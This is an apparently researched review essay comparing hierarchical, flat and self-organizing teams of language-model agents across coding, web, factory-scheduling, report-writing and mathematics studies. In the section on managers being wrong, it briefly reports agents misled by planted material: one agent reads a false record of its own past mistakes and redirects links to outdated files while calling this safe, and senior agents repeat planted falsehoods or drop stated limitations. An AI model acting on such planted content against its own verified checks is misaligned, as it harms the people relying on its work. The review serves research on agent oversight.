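The study's best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The explanation is that coordination adds about the same overhead whether or not the single agent needed help, while a single agent that already does well leaves less room for improvement.

The number comes from a statistical model that predicts success from the language model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. If P is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average, the fitted benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × P. This reaches zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. If only that coefficient varied,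 the benefit could reach zero anywhere from a third of a standard deviation below the average to two thirds above it.

The evidence for the fading benefit is also weaker under a stricter test. The 260 results come from only six tasks, and results on the same task tend to rise and fall together. After a correction for this, the p-value of the term for the fading benefit (the 0.236 above) rose from 0.004 to 0.105. Kim and colleagues call the fading benefit their most robust finding, but this seems too strong. The term that held up most clearly was the single agent's score by itself. Its coefficient is positive, which mostly means that teams do better on problems that are also easier for single agents. A term related to the fading benefit did hold up, which indicates that arrangements that spread errors lose more where the single agent is already good.

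The threshold did better as a rule of thumb. On software repair and command-line tasks, it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases. The clearest exception was GPT-5, which fixed 65% of the bugs alone and 70% in a flat team. If the test compares a single agent with the best of the four teams, though, it is fairly easy to be right that a team will help below the threshold, because each score covers 20 problems and the highest of four noisy scores will often beat a weak single agent by luck. The rule also failed on the office tasks, where the flat team improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

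The 45% threshold is of little help in choosing between a hierarchy and a flat team. On command-line tasks, single agents scored well below 45% on average, and adding an orchestrator still made the results worse.

The full statistical model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation among results not used to fit it. A much simpler version, which uses only the AI model's ability and the number of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so all the measures of coordination together add very little. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues reported an R² of 0.513 for an earlier version with 180 configurations and four tasks, so the fit weakened when they added two more tasks.

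The model is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a model that used only the language model's ability. But these configurations came from the same six tasks. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole task, the model predicted that task's success rates poorly.

### Newer models

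Kim and colleagues also tried three models that they had not used to fit the equation, all on web browsing.

| Model | Single agent | Orchestrator-worker | Flat team | Hybrid team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The equation predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three models, at 56%, but it was wrong each time. The flat team's advantage on web browsing was also inconsistent. It tied using one model, won using another and lost using the third. Both kinds of team beat the single agent in every case, which fits the idea that teams help when a single agent scores at or below about 45%.

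Even these models are now old, and later evidence on coding is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, October 2026) found the opposite for hierarchical teams of GPT-5.6 models. In its main benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program whose code it can't read, along with the documentation, and must write a program that behaves the same way. Across 200 such tasks, a lead agent with four or five workers beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

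The gains were largest on the easier tasks, where a simple ceiling on the value of teams would have made them smallest. But Kim and colleagues asked whether a team makes better use of a fixed budget, while Samway and colleagues asked what a developer gets for spending more. A team could easily fail to make better use of a fixed budget and still produce gains when the developer spends more.

Samway and colleagues had no flat team, but they tested whether a strict hierarchy performs worse because it keeps workers from messaging one another. They let every agent message any other, which turned the hierarchy into a hybrid. The two stronger models scored about the same with the change, and the weakest lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Workers sent one another less than one message per task, and 84% of messages in the strongest team went to the lead, which would have received the workers' results anyway.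 The strict hierarchy therefore seems to have lost nothing here by restricting messages, although agents that were better at talking to their peers might have gained more from messaging them.

What the lead delegated mattered much more. When workers only explored the original program and helped to plan, and the lead wrote and checked the code itself, the team did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. This fits Simon's account of tasks that divide well. Several agents can probe different features of a program without interfering with one another, but the pieces of code they write have to fit together. Delegating the code-writing worked best on a second benchmark, where the file layout is supplied and much of the planning is therefore already done.

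The same distinction explains when cheap workers are good enough. Samway and colleagues measured efficiency as the points a team gained over a single agent, divided by the extra cost. When the workers planned, strong models gained 3.8 points per extra $100, and a much cheaper model gained 51. When the cheap workers wrote code, the team scored lower than the lead alone, losing 12 points per extra $100.

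Kim and colleagues found that on web browsing, hierarchies that combined different models scored 12.6 points lower on average than hierarchies built only from the stronger model, while mixed flat teams scored 2 points higher. In a hierarchy, one weak agent in the wrong position can lower the whole team's performance. This complicates the advice to use different models so that a reviewer doesn't share a worker's blind spots.

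### Dividing the task without giving up control

A developer can choose a setup between full central control and none. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested both extremes and 13 settings between them, using five agents and one open model from 2025, Qwen3-Next-80B. At the centralized extreme, a controller planned the work, chose workers and reviewed their output. At the decentralized extreme, each agent decided whether to answer a question, split it up or forward it to a peer. In the settings between them, a coordinator divided the question into pieces and sent some to the centralized system and the rest to the decentralized one.

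| Questions | Central controller | Flat network | Best setting in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| The same, after practice on similar questions | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| Graduate-level problems (RBench-T) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
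| A further reasoning set (SMFR) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% |

The largest deficit for a hierarchy in any of these experiments was on the puzzles, where the flat network led by 74 points. Most of that gap disappeared when the coordinator first cut each puzzle into small pieces and then sent nearly all of them to the same central controller, which raised the hierarchy's accuracy from 21.7% to 75.0%. The hierarchy therefore seems to have done badly largely because it gave the controller the whole problem at once. Peng and colleagues caution that the intermediate settings also changed how the system carried out the work and combined the answers, so they can't attribute the improvement to the division alone.

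The best-performing settings show the same pattern. On the graduate-level problems and on SMFR, the best setting sent almost every piece to the central controller. On the exam questions without practice, the best setting sent every piece to the flat network. In these three cases, the setting that beat both extremes barely mixed the two kinds of control, and dividing the question first probably accounted for much of the improvement.

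I would not read much into the exact scores. The hierarchy and the flat network use different software, so they differ in more than who has authority. Both had also practiced on other BBH-style puzzles, which may have helped the flat network in particular. The reversal on the exam questions after practice rests on two runs of the flat network, which scored roughly 46% and 82%.

### Scheduling a factory

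Agents in the tasks so far could mostly work without disturbing one another. In a factory, sending a job to one machine changes what the other agents can do, because it lengthens a queue or uses up part of an energy budget. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of problem, in which agents schedule ten jobs in a simulated plant with five areas and twelve work cells while machines break down and new work arrives. The agents act only when an event calls for a decision.

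The benchmark keeps the factory the same and changes who may decide:

- Under central control, the plant agent assigns each job directly to a cell, which has to accept.
- In the layered hierarchy, the plant agent picks an area, the area agent picks a cell, and any failure goes back up the chain.
- Under bidding, cells compete for jobs and can refuse them, although a mediator still settles the result.
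- Under local autonomy, cells can refuse jobs and areas can reroute them, and the plant agent steps in only when that fails.

Each arrangement ran with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 in two software frameworks, for 30 simulated episodes per combination of model and framework. The table shows averages across the six combinations. Lateness is the total for finished jobs, in simulated time, and violations are breaches of limits such as the energy budget.

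| Arrangement | Jobs finished (of 10) | Lateness | Violations | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 9.8 | 250 | 32 | 118 |
| Layered hierarchy | 8.9 | 141 | 52 | 112 |
| Bidding | 9.5 | 148 | 55 | 319 |
| Local autonomy | 5.2 | 68 | 24 | 93 |

Bidding, the closest thing here to a flat team, cut lateness by about 40% compared with central control, but the agents broke more limits and sent almost three times as many messages. With GPT-5.4 in one of the frameworks, the bidding agents finished every job but sent 471 messages per episode, four times as many as under central control.

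The layered hierarchy was about as punctual as bidding and used a third of the messages, but it left an average of 1.2 jobs unfinished, compared with 0.5 under bidding. Most of that difference came from GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5. With Gemini 3 Flash, the averages were 0.3 and 0.2. Routing every decision through one agent therefore makes a factory much less punctual, but a chain of command with a middle layer may make little difference to punctuality.

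The low lateness under local autonomy is misleading, because jobs that never finish don't count as late. GPT-5.4 completed only about three in ten jobs under this arrangement, while Gemini 3 Flash completed nine in ten. When agents can refuse work, the outcome seems to depend much more on how a particular model uses that right. Wang, Yang and colleagues also report that central control got considerably worse as the scheduling problems became harder, so it may not finish jobs as reliably in larger factories.

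### Tasks where the hierarchy does best

Financial analysis is the clearest case in which a hierarchy performs no worse than a flat team. The orchestrator-worker team scored 63%, two points above the flat team and 28 above the single agent, so a developer who prefers a hierarchy because it is easier to read loses no performance by choosing it. The questions split naturally among workers. One can read the news and regulation, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. Each can start without the others' results, and the orchestrator can combine their three short reports without having read all the documents. The flat team did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the gain over the single agent came from dividing the work.

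OrgAgent's results on the reading test also favored the hierarchy, by a much wider margin. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the central controller beat the flat network by 14 points on competition mathematics. The best setting there, which aimed to send about four fifths of the pieces to the controller, scored even higher.

A hierarchy probably also does no worse than a flat team at rebuilding a program from its behavior, since letting workers message each other directly did not raise the hierarchy's score. This was also the only one of these tasks on which the hierarchy ran with models from the second half of 2026. On this task, a developer does not have to trade performance for a clear chain of command, but still has to decide whether the improvement over a single agent is worth three to seven times the price.

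## Does giving a manager agent authority over the others improve the work?

Most comparisons of hierarchies and flat teams so far have varied several things at once, such as who could message whom, how many agents took part and who combined the answers. Agachan and colleagues came closer to testing authority by itself. They compared two nearly identical teams, only one of which had a Manager that could send work back. The other team wrote slightly better market reports and used a third fewer tokens.

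### The loop-back experiment

The experiment covered 43 gaming laptops sold on Amazon, each with at least five customer reviews. Each team wrote one report per laptop, 86 in all. For each laptop, Agachan and colleagues randomly assigned five models from different companies to the roles and used the same assignment for both teams. The same five models then graded every report from 1 to 5. Writing clarity is the average of the grades for structure, coherence and conciseness. Utility is the average of the grades for actionability, analysis of root causes and strategic depth.

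| Average per report | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Tokens | 49,370 | 74,781 |
| Time | 210 seconds | 282 seconds |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The differences in quality are small. For both utility and writing clarity, the flat team led by about 0.09 points on a five-point scale. The standardized gaps were d = 0.42 for utility (p = 0.009) and d = 0.34 for clarity (p = 0.030), where d is the average gap between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, so it can be large even when the average gap is small. Each report received 15 grades for utility, three from each of five judges, so a gap of 0.09 is roughly equivalent to the judges taking one point off one or two of them. The largest gap on any single quality was 0.20 points, for conciseness.

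A script also checked the hardware specifications in each report against the product listing, and both teams made almost no errors. In a stricter version of the check, 85 of the 86 reports gave every listed specification correctly, and the one error was in a report from the hierarchical team. The Manager had almost nothing to correct, so we can't tell from this result whether authority helps a team catch factual mistakes.

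The hierarchy used 51.5% more tokens and took 34% longer. It added about 10 cents to the 25-cent cost of writing a report. The reports were no better, though a developer would happily pay the extra 10 cents if they had been.

The teams differed in a few ways besides the authority link. The hierarchical Manager read the whole shared record after every step, while the flat Manager read only the latest output. More importantly, the flat Writer never wrote a second draft. The experiment therefore compares one draft with up to three, and it can't separate the effect of being ordered to revise from the effect of revising at all. A third team, in which the Writer revised once without being ordered to, would have helped separate them.

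### What changed when the Writer revised

The hierarchical Manager sent work back in 32 of the 43 runs, and in 31 of those the Writer produced at least one more draft. Agachan and colleagues recovered all the drafts from the logs, so they could compare the text before and after the Manager sent it back.

The first drafts closely resembled the flat team's reports in length, variety of vocabulary and number of hedging words, such as "may", "could" and "suggests". In the runs with a second draft, hedging words then rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 1,000 words, and the text grew by 38 words on average. Little else changed. The median revision kept 88% of the previous draft, and none was a substantial rewrite. In a hypothetical case, a Writer that had blamed broken hinges on a design flaw might now say that the reports of broken hinges "may suggest" one.

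Agachan and colleagues think the Writer softens its claims and adds qualifications because it has to respond to criticism, but doesn't rethink the analysis. The comparison of drafts supports this well, because the product, the model and the role stay the same and only the revision is new. The final hierarchical reports contained 53% more hedging words per 1,000 than the flat ones, but that is only about two extra words.

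The evidence that each revision lowered quality is weaker. Writing clarity averaged 4.48 in runs where the Manager sent nothing back, 4.39 after one request, 4.36 after two, and 3.79 in three runs where the Manager asked for a third revision and the software blocked it. Agachan and colleagues estimate a loss of 0.14 points per request, but only 0.07 without those three runs. In one of the three, the software had also attached 576 words of the Analyst's notes to the end of the report, which probably lowered its grade for conciseness. If the three runs had scored as well as the average of the other 40, the flat team's lead in writing clarity would have been about 0.05 points instead of 0.09.

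Caution is also needed because the Manager chose which work to send back, and it probably chose weaker work more often. In addition, most runs with two requests contained only one rewrite, because the other request asked the Critic to check the report again. Having the judges grade the first drafts as well would be the clearest test, but Agachan and colleagues compared those drafts only on features of the text.

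### How far to trust the judges

The five judges agreed poorly on absolute grades. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was at most 0.17 for writing clarity and 0.30 for utility. This matters less for comparing the teams, because a harsh judge is harsh to both. On utility, all five judges favored the flat team on average, and the result holds whichever judge is left out. On writing clarity, GPT-5.4 leaned toward the other team, and leaving out any one of three other judges makes the result statistically insignificant.

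A more serious worry is that model judges may react to hedging differently than people do. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that model judges marked down answers containing phrases like "I'm not sure" even when the answers were correct, while human judges went by correctness. In one set, adding such phrases cut the share of correct answers that Llama 3 8B accepted from 95% to 48%. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the share fell only from 95% to 92%, so the much newer judges in the laptop experiment may have little of this bias. But they might still have penalized some hedges that a human reader would welcome.

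Some of those hedges were probably justified. Each laptop had about ten reviews, which is little evidence for the root cause of a fault, so "may" is often more accurate. A manager deciding whether to recall a product would want to know about that uncertainty. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their count of hedging words can't distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion.

Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote which. Excluding one tie, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 comparisons. One rater preferred it in 14 of 20 pairs and the other in 7 of 19. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this kind of authority didn't improve the reports, but rather weak evidence that human readers would find them worse.

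### Two studies that disagree

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) also found that flat teams did better than hierarchies. The study used four small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Each flat team had three, five or seven agents, which answered a question separately, debated for two to four rounds and took a majority vote. In the hierarchies, a leader told each subordinate how to approach the question, for example by looking for counterexamples, and then chose the final answer alone. The larger hierarchy also had two middle managers.

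Averaged over the four models, the flat teams scored 75% to the hierarchies' 65% on commonsense questions, 63% to 54% on questions that need several steps of reasoning, 56% to 46% on questions about social situations, and 42% to 39% at recognizing veiled hate speech. The size of the lead is uncertain, however, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. These accuracies imply an average lead of about eight points, but Muralidharan and colleagues report 5.3. Their separate test for the social questions shows a gap of less than one point, and they found significant differences only on the commonsense and multi-step reasoning questions.

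Voting may explain much of this. When several agents try the same question and vote, some of their mistakes cancel out, whereas a leader who decides alone can overrule a correct majority. The subordinates also followed different instructions, so their answers were less like repeated attempts at one question. A hierarchy whose leader had to accept the majority answer might have done as well as the flat team.

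Results from OrgAgent, the company of agents built by Wang and colleagues, suggest instead that a hierarchy can improve the work. Besides its large lead on the reading test, the hierarchy outscored the flat team on MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from several passages. The scores were 69.0 to 50.3 with GPT-5 mini, 57.6 to 48.4 with GPT-OSS-120B, and 32.6 to 14.6 with Llama 3.1 8B, although the Llama hierarchy's score varied widely between runs.

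Both of these tests use a score called F1, which measures the overlap in words between an answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is "Paris" and a team writes "The answer is Paris", the three extra words lower its F1 score to 40 out of 100. A team therefore scores higher if an agent trims the answer to the expected form. OrgAgent's hierarchy gave that job to one agent at the end, while in the flat team the same agent was one of several in a discussion. Some of the hierarchy's lead may come from this trimming.

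On the reading test, much of the hierarchies' lead came from declining to answer unanswerable questions, which earns full marks. The flat teams declined 0% to 3% of these questions, while the hierarchies, in their standard setting, declined 19% to 37%. If about half of all the questions were unanswerable, this difference accounts for roughly 18 points of the hierarchy's 32-point lead with GPT-OSS-120B and 10 points of its 35-point lead with GPT-5 mini. Declining these questions is a benefit, but it may have come from a separate review step, which a flat team could also adopt.

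A third comparison, in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), found that the way agents were organized "did not make much difference". Groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups were told to take assignments from a chief executive agent, while others had fixed roles or formed their own teams. All the games were bad, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal the benefits of a better structure.

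### Does authority help when the manager can check the work?

Agachan and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because authority improves the work when the manager can verify it and harms it when the manager can only offer an opinion. A manager can easily check a short answer to a reading question, but not the strategic depth of a market report. They also cite *Stay Focused* (2025), which found that debates between models drifted away from the problem in 76% to 89% of cases on tasks such as writing, compared with 7% to 21% on complex reasoning tasks.

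The explanation doesn't fit the earlier studies as neatly as they claim. All four of Muralidharan and colleagues' tasks have fixed answers, yet the hierarchy's significant losses were on commonsense and multi-step reasoning. The explanation can still be right if "verify" means that the manager itself can easily check an answer. The manager can't see the experimenters' answer key, so it can check a commonsense question only by answering it again. The debates that drifted had no manager with authority, so they are evidence about long discussions in general.

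In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how senior agents use material from the agents below them. They planted faults in that material and ran eight models on about 12,000 cases.

- Agents acting as judges received a lawyer's false statement about the history of a case, along with the correct record. They repeated the falsehood in 2.9% of rulings.
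- Agents chairing a scientific conference saw three vague reviews on one side and one specific review on the other. They followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, although agents that saw only the paper would have reached the same decision in 31%.
- Agents chairing a parliamentary inquiry cited evidence whose authors had stated two limitations, such as a small sample. In 47% of citations, they left out both.

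Reminding the agents of their duties lowered the last two figures to 28% and 33%. Managers therefore seem much better at catching errors they can look up than at judging the quality of what they read. Xie and colleagues had no flat team for comparison, though, and the judges may already have known the famous court cases. A second layer of management added little. The conference had a program chair who could overrule the first chair, but when the agents weren't reminded of their duties, the two agreed in 933 of 944 cases.

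In coding, managers' checks do improve the work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work, with seven models. In some, a separate critic ran its own tests and reported what it found. In others, the software simply rejected the agent's claim that the work was finished and told it to continue. The table shows the change in the percentage of tasks solved, in points, and the cost relative to no extra checking.

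| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without findings | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× |
| Critic that runs tests | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× |

Even a bare refusal helped, probably because a coding agent can test its own work when made to look again. But giving the agent evidence cost less, and it worked better on the command-line tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports similar limits to bare refusals. Coding agents told only that a check had failed repaired a third to a half of their mistakes in one round, and they more often broke things that had worked. Models that reviewed a finished program barely beat chance at judging whether it was correct, so their reviews are a poor basis for giving a manager the power to reject it.

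These results show that checking helps, but not that the checker needs authority, since the critic only returned its findings for the coding agent to act on. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested the need for authority more directly, with software that recomputes the numbers in a scientific paper while an agent edits it. When the software only sent a message after each edit, no planted error remained in any of the 24 papers. When it blocked faulty edits, the result was no better and the agent needed more turns. This suggests that a manager with good evidence may not need to give a capable worker orders.

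Weaker workers might fail even with both. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models complete and correct feedback on simple writing constraints, such as an exact word count, and allowed them eight revisions. The smallest model succeeded 17% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.8%. So for the best models, the quality of the feedback matters much more than the ability to follow it.

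### When the manager is wrong

Authority is most dangerous when a manager rejects good work. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. It made 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, while a reviewer from a different model family made 2.3 and was the only reviewer to raise accuracy significantly. The self-reviewing model did little damage because the agent that wrote the answers left 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected ones unchanged. The three it changed all became wrong. If the agent had obeyed every rejection, accuracy would have been lower than with no review.

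A worker's freedom to disagree can therefore protect the team, but agents don't always use it. In a case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent had stored some files correctly, then read notes containing a false record of its past mistakes in such work. It checked the files and confirmed they were current, but still redirected the links to outdated copies and called this the safe choice.

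It is unclear how much of this compliance depends on rank. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of five agents handling a clinical case, one of which always gave a biased recommendation. Telling the later agents how experienced that agent was, while also warning them that authorities can be wrong, raised the chain's error rate from 0% to 100%. But *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that agents followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, whether it came from an executive's order or from casual mentions by a few colleagues. If that also holds for criticism of a draft, a flat team in which peers ask for revisions could produce the same hedged reports.

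A manager could also choose between drafts. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tested a model that accepted or rejected revisions to open-ended writing. An independent model preferred the accepted revisions to the earlier drafts about 70% of the time, and preferred the rejected revisions to the earlier drafts about 52% of the time. This suggests that open-ended work can be checked to some extent, at least by a model's standards. In the laptop experiment, the Writer's latest draft always went into the report, even if an earlier one was better.

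### The power to stop the work

All of these experiments concern authority to demand another attempt or decide what the team accepts. None of them tested an agent's power to halt the work or refer it to a person, which matters more for oversight.

The Manager in the laptop experiment could end a run only by delivering the report as it stood, and in 13 of the 43 runs it did so without the Critic's approval. Once it had used its two rejections, its instructions required it to let the work go forward. It could not withhold the report or ask for help, even if it still found serious errors. OrgAgent's hierarchy could decline to answer, but even in its most cautious setting it answered at least 60% of the unanswerable questions.

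The evidence against forced revision doesn't apply to giving an agent the power to stop an action. An agent that halts a payment only has to detect that something looks wrong, not work out the solution. The worker doesn't have to rewrite anything, so it has no draft to fill with hedges. This power doesn't require a hierarchy either, since a developer could give it to the Critic in a flat team.

The main drawback of letting an agent stop work for a person to review would be false alarms. Suppose a team does 100 jobs, 80 of them sound, and an agent wrongly stops 35% of the sound ones, the same rate at which the self-reviewing model rejected correct answers. A person would then have to review 28 good pieces of work, as well as any bad work the agent caught, and might soon start approving them without reading. A developer could reduce false alarms by allowing a stop only when a test fails, or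 only before an action that is hard to undo.

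## What do agent teams gain when they organize themselves?

People designed the structure of nearly every team discussed so far, including the flat ones. Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would have to keep designing agent teams carefully, much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), he writes that he now thinks organizing work is another skill AI can learn. If he is right, developers who insist on a fixed, readable hierarchy may give up more performance as models improve.

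In a self-organizing team, the agents decide their own roles and how to divide the work. Such a team can beat a single agent simply because it is a team, so measuring the benefit of self-organization requires a comparison with a team whose structure is fixed.

### How a team learns a strategy

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) built two three-model teams that learn from their own past attempts. The mathematics team used o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and the science team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1. The researchers chose these older models because stronger ones already solve most problems in several benchmarks, which would hide any gain from teamwork.

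The teams learn strategies, which Pappu and colleagues write as P = (S, τ, α). S is an ordered list of conversation phases, τ is a prompt that sets norms for the whole team, and α gives each agent a role that lasts throughout. Each phase is

s_k = (A_k, r_k, f_k, π_k, ρ_k)

where A_k is the set of agents that take part and r_k is the number of rounds. The setting f_k determines whether the whole team receives a summary afterwards. The last two terms are instructions, π_k for everyone in the phase and ρ_k for particular agents.

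One learned strategy for mathematics has three phases. First, the agents state what they agree on and identify the weakest step in the argument. DeepSeek then looks for a missing case or an arithmetic error, and the other two agents may reply only with mathematical evidence. Finally, the team decides whether to keep the answer. The strategy doesn't specify how to divide up a particular problem, so the agents have to settle that in conversation.

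Learning starts with an ordinary debate, in which the agents solve a problem separately, exchange views for two rounds and vote. The agent that did best on the training problems then reads the transcripts and results, picks an earlier strategy and proposes up to three altered versions, which the team tries out. This happens six times for each training problem. The mathematics team trained on 15 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and the science team trained on 25 graduate-level questions.

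If a new strategy solves the problem it came from, the team tries it on five other problems. A separate copy of the model screens out any strategy that contains answers or facts from the training problems. The researchers then keep up to ten of the remaining strategies, chosen to complement one another, and freeze them.

On a new problem, the team runs all ten. Each run produces an answer and a short written argument for it, called a certificate. One agent acts as judge and picks the best-supported answer. The judge may reject a certificate only by naming a specific defect. So even in this team, one agent has the final say. The strategies, though written by an agent, are also as fixed by then as if a person had designed them.

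### Where the gain comes from

In one competition problem, all three agents started with a wrong answer but reached the right one together. The problem reduced to counting the divisors of a large number from its prime factors. o3-mini found the right method but counted five primes that appear once, when there are six. DeepSeek corrected this, which doubled the result from 1,920 to 3,840, and Claude checked the other counts.

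The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and physics problems and three sets of science and logic questions.

| Method | Mathematics and physics | Science and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| The same, voting over ten attempts | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| The debate from which learning started | 54.1% | 69.6% |
| Mixture of Agents | 57.3% | 71.2% |
| Learned strategies, three copies of one model | 56.0% | 70.9% |
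| Learned strategies, one model playing every role | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Self-organizing team | 66.7% | 72.8% |

On mathematics and physics, the team beat its strongest member by 18 points. But when o3-mini played every role, using about as much computation as the whole team, it reached 58.7%, so a single model could achieve more than half of that gain. The other eight points seem to depend on having different models, because three copies of o3-mini using the learned strategies did no better than o3-mini alone.

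The strategies transferred well on average, though unevenly. The team took the strategies it had learned from the 2024 AIME and used them unchanged on later competitions and on physics. It beat the single model playing every role by 17.5 points on the 2025 AIME, 2.7 on the 2026 AIME and 8.8 on physics, and tied with it on a harder competition. The second team used its own strategies on science and logic, where the average lead was under one point.

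The comparison with the original debate is better evidence about organization, because both used the same three models. The learned strategies scored 12.6 points higher on mathematics and physics and 3.2 points higher on science and logic. However, the team ran ten strategies and a judge chose among the results, while the debate ran once and ended in a vote. Some of the 12.6 points may therefore come from the extra attempts, and ten debates with the same judge would have been a fairer comparison.

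None of these methods is an orchestrator-worker team. Mixture of Agents comes closest, since one model combines the proposals of the others, but that model can't send them back for revision. The self-organizing team beat Mixture of Agents by nine points on mathematics and physics and by less than two on science and logic.

Pappu and colleagues also considered a perfect selector, which would pick the right answer whenever any member had produced it separately. It would score 59.0% on mathematics and physics. The team scored higher, so it must have found answers that no member had produced alone. This is good evidence that conversation adds something, but the selector had only one answer from each member, and several attempts by each might have produced some of the missing answers.

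### Recognizing correct reasoning

A team can produce the right answer and still fail to choose it. On science and logic, at least one of the ten certificates was correct for 87.9% of questions, but the judge's choice was correct for only 72.8%. A perfect selector choosing among the members' separate answers would have scored 79.6%.

To find out when a team outperforms its strongest member, Pappu and colleagues measured how easily an outsider can recognize correct reasoning. They showed ten models from outside the teams pairs of certificates, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often the models picked the right one. Teams generally gained more over their strongest member on benchmarks where the outside models picked correctly more often (rank correlation 0.90 across eight benchmarks, p = 0.005). Both measures were highest on the 2026 AIME, where the outside models were right 69% of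 the time and the team gained 29 points.

However, that gain is measured against a single agent. If we use the published scores to compare the team with the original debate instead, the rank correlation falls to about 0.52, which is too weak to rule out chance with only eight benchmarks. The finding is therefore much more useful for predicting when a team will beat one agent than for predicting when a learned organization will beat a fixed one.

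### Can people read the learned strategies?

All 20 strategies are written in plain English and have two to five phases, so a person could read the whole organization before it is used, which many hand-built systems don't allow.

Reading the strategies also reveals things a supervisor might want to change. Under one mathematics strategy, the team must give DeepSeek less influence if it keeps disagreeing with the other two agents, which could silence an agent that is right. In eight of the ten science strategies, Gemini has a special role as challenger, auditor or adjudicator. Gemini also wrote those strategies, without knowing which agent it was, and acts as the final judge. A developer who wanted independent review would probably make another model the final judge. The strategies put in writing the kind of power that was hard to see in the informal groups Freeman described.

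The work on a particular problem is harder to follow. The ten mathematics strategies call for 68 contributions to the discussion of each problem, and the ten science strategies call for 112, not counting the first attempts and the certificates. A supervisor would more likely read the winning certificate than the whole discussion, and the certificate doesn't have to record which agent contributed what.

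The certificates may not be legible in Kirchner and colleagues' sense, either, because readers may be unable to tell right ones from wrong ones. On six of the eight benchmarks, the outside models picked the right certificate only 52% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance, and on physics only 42%. These were small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and nobody tested human readers. Still, a team whose organization is easy to read can produce arguments that few readers can judge.

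Keeping just the organization readable seems to reduce performance very little, if at all. The agents had to write their strategies down anyway, because the next run used them as instructions. A developer could get the same benefit in other systems by requiring agents to propose an organization in writing and freezing it before the work starts.

### Structures designed by people

Designed structures can also produce large gains. Lattimer and colleagues built one to prove mathematical results and tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a research-level set. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organization solved 78%.

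Agents that work together tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an idea basin, and stay there. To address this, their system works in phases, first exploring alternatives and then having a team check each promising answer. This fits Sah and Stiglitz's model, because the strict check comes only after the agents have generated their ideas.

The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems solved, so each step adds five. Even if the phased system solved every problem that the team of four did and five more, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in 16. The gain from 35% to 78% is much harder to explain by chance, but it combines the benefit of having a team with the benefit of organizing it well.

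A second experiment kept the agents the same and changed only their grouping. Ten agents worked on programming tasks either as one group or as separate teams. The better grouping depended on the task and scored up to 13 points higher. Management researchers call this idea contingency theory, and it is an argument against using any single structure for every task, whether a hierarchy or a flat team. It leaves open who should choose the structure. A person who knows the task well can match the structure to it, while a self-organizing team would have to recognize the kind of task on its own.

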